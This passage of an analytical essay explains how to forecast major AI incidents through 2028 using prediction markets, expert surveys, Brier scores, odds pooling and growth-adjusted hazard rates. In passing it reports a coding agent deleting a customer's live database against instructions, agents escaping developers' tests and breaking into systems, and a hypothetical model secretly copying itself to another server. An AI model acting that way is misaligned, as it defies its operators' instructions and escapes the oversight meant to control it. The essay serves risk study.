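Traders lowered the chances for 2025 and 2026 but left those for 2027 and 2030 unchanged. They treated the months without an incident as a delay rather than as evidence that AI was safer than they had thought. The prices are also noisy. If no incident happens by the end of 2026, Manifold's July figures imply a 32% chance of one in the following three years, while its October figures imply 49%. One or two determined traders can cause a jump that large in such a small market.

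The rules leave much to the judgment of the market's creator, who planned to cancel the bets for any year with only borderline cases, which could include 2026. The creator's examples of qualifying events include a strike by AI-led military hardware that its operators did not intend and that would not have happened under manual control. The Minab strike might fit that description, depending on what an inquiry finds.

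Smaller markets cover related events. In Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, 26 traders gave a 25% chance on 9 May that an uncontrolled AI system would do more than $100 million of damage in 2026. Nothing in the public record clearly met that threshold by 5 December. In Manifold's *When will an AI-related event dominate the mainstream news cycle*, traders bet on when an AI story will lead the news at two or more major outlets for three days in a row. This is a rough test of public shock, although good news counts too. In April 2026, its 17 traders gave 21% to 2026 and 40% to 2027. The prices for all the answers added up to 104%, another sign of a thin market.

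### The insiders who expect an incident within a year

The insiders Axios interviewed gave the most alarming and least precise forecast. Axios published its report on 9 October 2026, so "six to 12 months" means between April and October 2027. The insiders thought the most likely cyberattack was one that would cut off access to financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Axios did not say how many people would have to lose these services, or for how long, for the forecast to be correct.

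The wording also changed as the story spread. In the Axios text, which appears in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), "many" insiders believe a major event "will occur", while in NDTV's version "several" believe one "could occur". A year without a major event would contradict the Axios wording but not NDTV's. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company's disaster scenarios "are not treated as inevitable".

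Insiders have a motive to exaggerate, but they also have information that others lack. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* notes that calling AI dangerous supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later models months ahead.

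Insiders with early access to a model can learn what it can do, but they learn much less about whether a bank or a water company could stop it. Security specialists such as Greg Notch, who doubts the largest scenarios, probably know more about those defenses. The insiders' forecast is good evidence that attackers' tools will improve in 2027 and weaker evidence that an attack will succeed on the scale they describe.

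### Why the numbers differ

The next table converts the main forecasts into yearly rates so that forecasts with different deadlines can be compared. The conversions are rough and assume a constant rate from the date of each forecast to its deadline.

| Event | Deadline | Who answered, and when | Chance | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | End of 2031 | 141 Metaculus forecasters, October 2025 | 80% | 0.26 |
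| Incident with 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | End of 2030 | About 70 Manifold traders, October 2025 | 71% | 0.24 |
| Malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage | End of 2031 | 41 Metaculus forecasters, October 2025 | 40% | 0.08 |
| Catastrophic outcome from weapons and cyberattacks, including intangible harm | Late 2030 | Experts in the MIT study, late 2025 | 21% | 0.05 |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | End of 2031 | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | About 16% | 0.03 |

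Different thresholds explain some of the gap between these forecasts. The two highest rates are for events that cause at least $1 billion in damage, which one bad software failure or cyberattack could do. Respondents to the institute's survey would surely have given higher answers if it had used the same threshold.

But the different thresholds can't fully explain the gap between the forecasts, so the two groups must also disagree about AI itself. Any malfunction that meets the larger Metaculus threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage would also meet the institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, so it can't be more likely than the institute's broader event. Yet Metaculus forecasters gave it a 40% chance, while the institute's experts gave the broader event about 16%.

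Selection is a likely reason, because Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who worry about AI disasters are probably more willing to spend time on a question about them. The institute put the same questions to everyone on its panel. Small markets have the same weakness as Metaculus, and their traders have little reason to correct a price when the bet may not pay out until 2031. Only eight traders produced the 3% chance by 2030 in Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which concerns a million deaths. The institute's panel is therefore the better guide to what informed people think, although Metaculus and Manifold have better-worded questions.

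Rules about cause can matter as much as the threshold. In one Manifold market on whether AI will have caused 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035, the creator allows deaths from self-driving cars to be added up across a whole fleet. The answer could be yes even if the cars were safer than human drivers and had saved thousands of lives. Rules about timing can also exclude events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

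### How settled forecasts have done

People tend to remember the predictions that came true. Harford describes how Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, heavily advertised his successes even though his methods worked poorly. Forecasting questions with a fixed deadline and written criteria avoid this bias because the failures stay on the record.

The usual measure of accuracy for such questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

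Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened on 19 December 2025 and asked about attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. Even a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million would have counted, as long as a government or an established security company linked the attack to a state and credible reports described it as AI-enabled. The 67 forecasters gave a final probability of 4%, and the answer was no. Their final Brier score was therefore 0.04², or 0.0016. It would have been 0.96², or 0.92, if the answer had been yes.

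The score of 0.0016 overstates their accuracy because it uses the last forecast before the question closed, when there was almost no time left for an attack. An average over all six months would be a fairer test.

Even a fair Brier score is a weak test of forecasts of rare events. Suppose there are 25 questions like RAND's, each with a true chance of 4%, and the event happens in exactly one of them. A forecaster who always says 4% gets an average score of 0.0384. One who always says 0%, wrongly treating such attacks as impossible, gets 0.0400, which is only slightly worse. Overestimates show up more clearly, since someone who always says 20% gets 0.064.

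Two Metaculus questions about cyberattacks before 2025 also resolved no. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) covered disasters widely attributed to an AI cyberattack, and its 84 forecasters gave a final probability of about 1%. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) covered attacks in which language models play an important part, and its 132 forecasters gave a final probability of 0.4%.

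The chance of three noes was 95% if the final forecasts on these three questions were exactly right, and still 74% if the true chances of a yes were five times higher. The forecasters did well, but the results would probably have been the same if they had badly underestimated the risk.

In the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament, which ended in June 2023, Metaculus users answered 43 questions about cybersecurity. Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck (2023), in *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament*, report that 31 of the questions with a clear result were yes/no questions, and that the answer to 30 of those was no. The crowd gave the correct answer a probability above 50% on 28 of the 31, while someone who always answered no would have been right on 30.

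The organisers scored the answers on a logarithmic scale, where 50% earns 0 and complete confidence in the right answer earns 1. The crowd averaged 0.43, better than the 0.29 that Metaculus users usually achieve. But a person who had given every yes/no question a 10% chance would have scored about 0.75. Nobody could have known in advance that 10% would work so well, but the crowd evidently gave too much probability to dramatic events, even when a similar event had happened once before.

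Brooks and colleagues also could not resolve six questions, in some cases because companies had stopped publishing the statistics needed. Forecasts of AI incidents have the same problem when a company or a government won't say what role its AI played.

Individual predictions have often been too early, like Willison's repeated forecasts of a disaster with coding agents and the earlier warnings of nuclear terrorism. In December 2024, the venture capitalist Rob Toews predicted in Forbes that the first real AI safety incident would come in 2025, such as a model secretly copying itself to another server. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database against instructions. Toews was right if that counts as a "real" incident, but if a real incident requires an AI to escape its developers' control, the clearest case came a year later at Hugging Face.

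#### A market on a "warning shot"

The Hugging Face attack is also relevant to the Manifold question *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, which traders gave an 18% chance in December 2025. To count as a warning shot, an event had to make at least two organisations from a list that includes OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft sharply change direction and put much more effort into making AI safe.

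There is a good case for yes, since OpenAI called the attack a warning shot and the heads of three of these organisations later backed a slowdown. The case for no is that supporting a slowdown is not the same as carrying one out, and that the market excludes gradual changes of attitude after several smaller events. The traders' Brier score is 0.67 if the answer is yes and 0.03 if it is no, and the answer depends on how one person reads the word "sharply".

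The attack is also evidence against generalizing from the run of cybersecurity questions that resolved "no". Major incidents have arrived more slowly than many people expected, but prominent incidents came quickly in 2026. The resolved questions also mostly covered a period before models such as Claude Mythos could write working exploits in large numbers.

### Whether people underestimate harm as they underestimated progress

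Forecasts of AI progress have instead been mostly too low. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best score had already reached 94% by September.

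If the same people forecast both progress and harm, their estimates of harm may be too low as well. The argument is strongest for exposure. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, they had reached $100 billion by July. So customers were paying for more AI work than forecasters had expected.

It is weaker for harm itself, which also depends on defences, who has access to the models and where companies use them. In the 18 months that Todd reviewed, AI progress far exceeded most forecasts, yet no undisputed major incident happened. Traders on Manifold overestimated the near-term risk during part of that time, when they gave a 15% chance to an incident by the end of 2025. The company leaders' good record on progress doesn't carry over to their warnings, because it comes from predicting what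 their own products would do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios give some idea of how much an error about AI progress should change a forecast of major incidents. The median expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress, a more than twelvefold increase. Expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 rose by about half, from $46 billion under slow progress to $70 billion under rapid progress. Major incidents are much more like cybercrime than like the death of 800 million people, so the right multiplier for them is probably closer to 1.5 than to 12.

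Suppose the experts who implied a 16% chance by 2031 were assuming slow progress. Raising their rate by half would make the chance 22%, and tripling it would make it 40%. Both multipliers are assumptions, and both probably overcorrect, since some of the experts will have expected rapid progress. A forecaster who thinks the panel underestimated AI should still raise its figure, but that belief alone doesn't justify going as high as the 80% on Metaculus.

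## Combining the evidence into a dated forecast, and revising it

Estimates of the chance of a major incident differ depending on whether they are based on older technologies, AI's own record, causal pathways or other people's forecasts, and some of these estimates rest on the same facts. To get a single figure, a forecaster has to combine them without counting any fact twice. Two example questions are whether an AI malfunction will cause a major incident within twelve months of 5 December 2026, and whether one will by the end of 2028. An incident counts if it begins before the deadline, even if an inquiry finds only later that the AI caused it.

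### Three inputs for a malfunction

NotPetya, counted as the first major disaster for networked software, should be replaced in the record of older technologies because it was a deliberate attack. The closest malfunction is the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, if its direct costs exceeded $1 billion. With that change, four of the five technologies had a first disaster in a combined 106 years, counted from mass use, or about one every 26 years. The gamma formula then updates this rate with AI's own record. If a year of AI use at the 2026 level carries a 1 in 26 chance of a first disaster, and use grows by half each year, the chance for the next twelve months is 5%.

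That figure assumes there was no major incident in the past four years. If an inquiry blames the targeting system for the Minab strike, the count becomes one and the chance rises to 10%. If such a finding has a 20% probability, the overall chance is 0.8 × 5.2% + 0.2 × 10.1%, or about 6%.

The pathway estimate for AI agents that break into systems on their own was 0.08 major incidents a year. Adding 0.04 for two other kinds of malfunction, faulty updates and errors in military targeting, gives 0.12 a year, or an 11% chance of at least one major incident in a year.

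Published forecasts need converting to fit the question. Expert forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied about 0.03 events a year with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, from any AI cause. Tripling that rate to allow for this question's lower damage threshold, then halving it to leave only malfunctions, gives 0.045 a year, or a 4% chance of at least one such event in a year. Forecasts on the Metaculus question about malfunctions of the right size implied 0.26 a year, or 23%. Giving the institute's panel twice the weight, because its members did not choose which question to answer, gives a combined estimate of 8%.

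| Input | Sourced | Assumed | Chance in twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older technologies, updated on AI's record | Dates of the disasters; recent growth in ChatGPT users | Start of mass use; CrowdStrike's direct costs; future growth; 20% for a finding on Minab | 6% |
| Causal pathways | Nothing | All the rates | 11% |
| Published forecasts | The survey and Metaculus figures | Both conversions and the weights | 8% |

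These inputs overlap. The published forecasts partly repeat the first row, because the forecasters knew that AI had not yet caused an undisputed disaster and many probably had older technologies in mind. The earlier calculation about strong and weak barriers has no row because it reuses the same four years. The break-ins of July 2026 can affect only the pathway estimate, since both groups of forecasters answered before then.

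### Two ways to pool

The simplest way to combine estimates is to average them. The average of 10%, 20% and 50% is 27%. The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, also called logarithmic pooling. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the odds here are 1/9, 1/4 and 1. Their product is 1/36, the cube root of that is 0.303, and converting back to a probability (0.303/1.303) gives 23%.

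The two methods differ much more when one estimate is very low. If the 10% becomes 0.1%, the average falls to 23%, but the geometric mean falls to 6%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking experts seriously when they give low probabilities. That sensitivity helps if the person who said 0.1% had good grounds for it, and hurts if they chose the number carelessly.

Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. Their estimates were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group published the geometric mean of odds, 10%. The plain average would have been 17%.

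The correct method depends on what the numbers mean. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows this by simulating situations with known answers. Averaging is right when the estimates describe alternative cases and only one can be true. One Samotsvety forecaster reasoned this way. They gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of the million deaths at 70% if it did and 20% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%. The Minab adjustment above has the same form.

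Multiplying the odds without taking a root is right when the forecasters started from even odds and each then saw independent evidence. If two such forecasters both say 20%, the combined chance is about 6%, because each has a separate reason for doubt. But if both read the same report, the combined chance is still 20%, which is what the geometric mean of the odds gives. The three inputs above overlap so much that multiplying their odds would make the forecast far too confident.

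Tests on real forecasts mostly favour the geometric mean, by a modest margin. In 2014 Satopää and colleagues compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 people had answered. The geometric mean of odds beat the average and the median, and did better still when the researchers pushed the result further from 50%, which forecasters call extremising. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.116, slightly better than the average's 0.122. Giving recent forecasts more weight made a bigger difference than the choice between the two methods, since the geometric mean scored 0.130 without it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cautions that plain averaging frequently beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit the quirks of past data.

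Extremising, which means pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%, makes sense when people hold different pieces of information, because each of them is too cautious on their own. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, within its model, that a small push is more likely to improve the forecast than to worsen it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also considers when to pull a forecast back instead, which depends on how much information the experts share. Forecasters of AI incidents share most of their evidence, so there is little case for extremising. The effect would also be large, since multiplying the log odds by 1.5 turns 8% into 2.5%.

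For the malfunction inputs of 6%, 11% and 8%, both methods give 8%. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because many of the numbers are assumptions, and a forecaster who chooses them one after another will tend to avoid a result that looks out of place. Low values for the three inputs (1%, 1% and 4%) give a geometric mean of 2%, and high values (12%, 33% and 23%) give 21%.

### From one probability to a set of dates

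An 8% chance in twelve months corresponds to an average hazard rate of 0.083 a year, since 1 − exp(−0.083) is 0.08. The rate should rise as use grows and some of the present barriers weaken. The earlier weighing of those barriers put it at about 2.3 times its present level by the end of 2028, which is growth of roughly 50% a year. The expected number of incidents over t years is then

0.083 × (1.5^t − 1) / 0.5

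The expected number of incidents is 0.083 for one year and 0.219 for the 2.07 years from 5 December 2026 to the end of 2028, which gives a 20% chance of at least one incident by then. A constant rate would give 16%. The low and high inputs give 5% and 46%.

For misuse, the best starting point is the record of billion-dollar cyberattacks, which happen about 0.4 times a year. If AI is a main cause of one in four, the chance of such an attack in the next twelve months is 10%. The survey on computer worms provides a second estimate. If there is a 40% chance that AI makes the most powerful hacking tools widely available in the coming year, AI adds 12 percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion worm by the experts' figures and four by the superforecasters'. Pooling those gives 7%. The geometric mean of the two estimates is 8%, though they are not fully independent because both draw on NotPetya.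 Adding two points for other kinds of misuse, such as a biological attack, brings the misuse forecast to 10%.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) gives a reason to raise the forecast. In an August letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. But the letter called for stronger defences, and some of that work may have happened since. It also included no probability to combine with other forecasts.

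Forecasting a catastrophe also requires an assumption about how often a major incident grows a hundredfold. If incidents become rarer in proportion to their size, one major incident in 100 will reach $100 billion. Shared models and self-spreading attacks could make the largest events more common, so the table uses one in 50. It applies the same 50% growth to every column and adds the hazard rates for malfunction and misuse to get the chance of either.

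| By | Malfunction | Misuse | Either | Catastrophe from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | 4% | 5% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 5 December 2027 | 8% | 10% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 31 December 2027 | 9% | 11% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 30 June 2028 | 14% | 17% | 28% | 0.7% |
| 31 December 2028 | 20% | 24% | 39% | 1.0% |

Prices on Manifold, a prediction market, are not among the inputs to this forecast, so they can serve as a rough check. If 2026 ends without a major incident, the October 2025 prices imply a 27% chance of one in 2027 and a 39% chance for 2027 and 2028 together. Traders put more of the risk in 2027 than this forecast does, but their probability for the two years together is the same. The check relies on a single thinly traded market, and its prices are over a year old.

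The catastrophe column is the least certain. If one major incident in 20 becomes a catastrophe, the chance of one by the end of 2028 is 2.4%, and if one in 100 does, it is 0.5%. Samotsvety's forecast of 10% over ten years would come to about 2% over the same 25 months if the risk were constant. Its question was narrower in that it counted only deaths, not financial losses, but broader in that it added up deaths over a year and included wars in which AI played a part.

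### What a quiet year should change

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of a major incident is 50% and that it is 5%. The chance for the coming year is halfway between, at 27.5%. If the year passes quietly, the forecaster should trust the high figure less, because a quiet year was much less likely under it. Belief in the high figure falls to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 34%

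and the chance for the next year falls to about 21%. After a second quiet year it is 15%, and after a fourth 8%. Someone who still says 27.5% after four quiet years has learned nothing from them.

The estimate can rise even after a year without an incident if AI use grows fast enough. In the malfunction example, the estimate based on older technologies and a clean AI record was 5% for the next twelve months. If no incident occurs in those months and use again grows by half, the estimate for the following year is 7%, because the extra use raises it more than the incident-free year lowers it.

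The same reasoning applies to the industry insiders who told Axios in October to expect a major event within six to 12 months. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) mentions both agents that escape from a company's tests and criminals who find new uses for available models, so the "either" column is the right comparison. If the insiders meant an 80% chance by 9 October 2027, and a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that they are right and a 75% chance that the correct figure is 17%, the forecaster's overall estimate for that year is 33%. If nothing happens, the forecaster should lower the chance that the insiders are right from 25% to 7%, and the estimate for the following year to 22% before allowing for any growth.

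When that belief should fall depends on how literally the forecaster takes "six to 12 months". If the insiders meant that the event would come between April and October 2027, its absence over the winter is no evidence against them, and the forecaster should lower the belief only as those six months pass without it.

Geoffrey Hinton's warning has a clearer end date. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* dates his interview to 3 November 2026 and reports that the financial outage he had in mind would last a week. His "later this year or next year" covers about 14 months. If he meant 80%, spread evenly over those months, and no crisis has happened, his probability should be 77% at the start of 2027, 63% at the end of June and 22% with a month to go. Anyone who still says 80% in December 2027 is in effect forecasting for a later deadline.

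### Signs worth watching

Forecasters can revise their estimates before a disaster happens or a deadline passes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find which earlier events would be most informative. They asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters what would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that chance.

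A question's value is the probability that the sign will appear multiplied by how much it would change the forecast, so the value is low if the sign almost certainly won't appear or would change nothing. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, the most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. A well-known bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test scored less than a twentieth as much. Only eight people answered, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but the method also works for nearer events.

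The next table applies it to malfunctions. The chance that a malfunction causes a major incident between the start of July 2027 and the end of 2028 is 16%. Each row shows what that figure should become if a sign appears by the end of June 2027, and if it doesn't. All the inputs are assumptions, but the two revised forecasts must average 16% when weighted by the chances that the sign does and doesn't appear. So a forecaster who would raise the forecast if a sign appears must lower it, at least slightly, if it doesn't.

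| Sign by the end of June 2027 | Chance of the sign | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent, unasked, stops a power, hospital or payment service for several hours | 15% | 32% | 13% | 4.8 |
| A faulty model update disrupts thousands of organisations at once | 20% | 24% | 14% | 3.2 |
| Agents escape another test, and defenders contain them | 70% | 17% | 14% | 1.4 |
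| Most large infrastructure operators require human approval for dangerous commands | 10% | 11% | 17% | 1.0 |
| An inquiry blames the AI system for the Minab strike | 5% | 22% | 16% | 0.6 |

Another contained escape would make headlines but should hardly change the forecast, because one is already likely. The disruption of a real service deserves much more weight, since it would show that an agent had reached a critical system and that the operators had failed to stop the agent in time. The rows also overlap. For example, a faulty update could stop hospital services, and a forecaster who applied both increases in full would count one event twice.

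For misuse, the sign to watch for is a freely downloadable model that lets moderately skilled hackers build tools for taking over very widely used software. A forecaster can base the size of the revision on the worm survey, in which superforecasters said they would triple their probability of a $10 billion worm if such a model appeared, and experts said they would multiply theirs by 3.5.

A bad sign can also make later disasters less likely, if people respond to it. The experts in the conditional-trees project thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems first deprived many people of rights or services, for example by freezing their assets. But in a related project, the institute found that participants who were worried about AI expected the long-run risk to fall after incidents that killed many people or caused great damage, mostly because society would react. The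 groups were small and the events were different, so these results don't establish a general rule. For a forecast that ends in 2028, forecasters should usually raise the probability first, because the danger is apparent immediately while laws and repairs take time, and they can lower it when the repairs pass a test.

### Common errors

People tend to move their thresholds once something has happened. Someone who predicted a billion-dollar disaster may say the Hugging Face attack proved them right, although it did no such damage, and someone who predicted no disaster may decide, after a damning inquiry into Minab, that targeting software isn't really AI. Written rules limit both. As *probability of ai caused disaster* points out, Manifold's question counts only direct damage and excludes falls in share prices caused by lost reputation. If an agent's mistake cost a bank $50 million and bad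 publicity then took $3 billion off its market value, the question would still resolve to no.

A vivid story can make an event seem more common than it is. Curi's article uses the breaches at South Korean banks to show "the damage one person can do", and several other outlets repeated the story. The breaches were a single campaign, and their known harm is far below $1 billion. A forecaster should count the campaign once, however often it is reported, as evidence of how capable a single attacker has become.

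Ignoring growth in use causes larger errors in longer-range forecasts. At a constant rate of 0.083 major malfunctions a year, the chance of at least one by the end of 2031 is 34%. If the rate grows by 50% a year throughout, the chance is 68%. Nobody knows whether growth will last that long, but different assumptions about it could explain part of the apparent gap between calm and alarmed forecasters, even if they agree about the danger today.

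Some people forecast a major AI incident within the next year, then renew the forecast when none happens. If someone gives an 80% chance in each of five successive years, five years without an incident would have only a 0.03% chance if the forecasts were right. At 17% a year, the chance would be 39%. People who renew such a forecast often have a good reason, such as a new model that is much better at hacking. They should still record the old forecast as a miss, lower their probability to account for the year without an incident, and start the new forecast from there.
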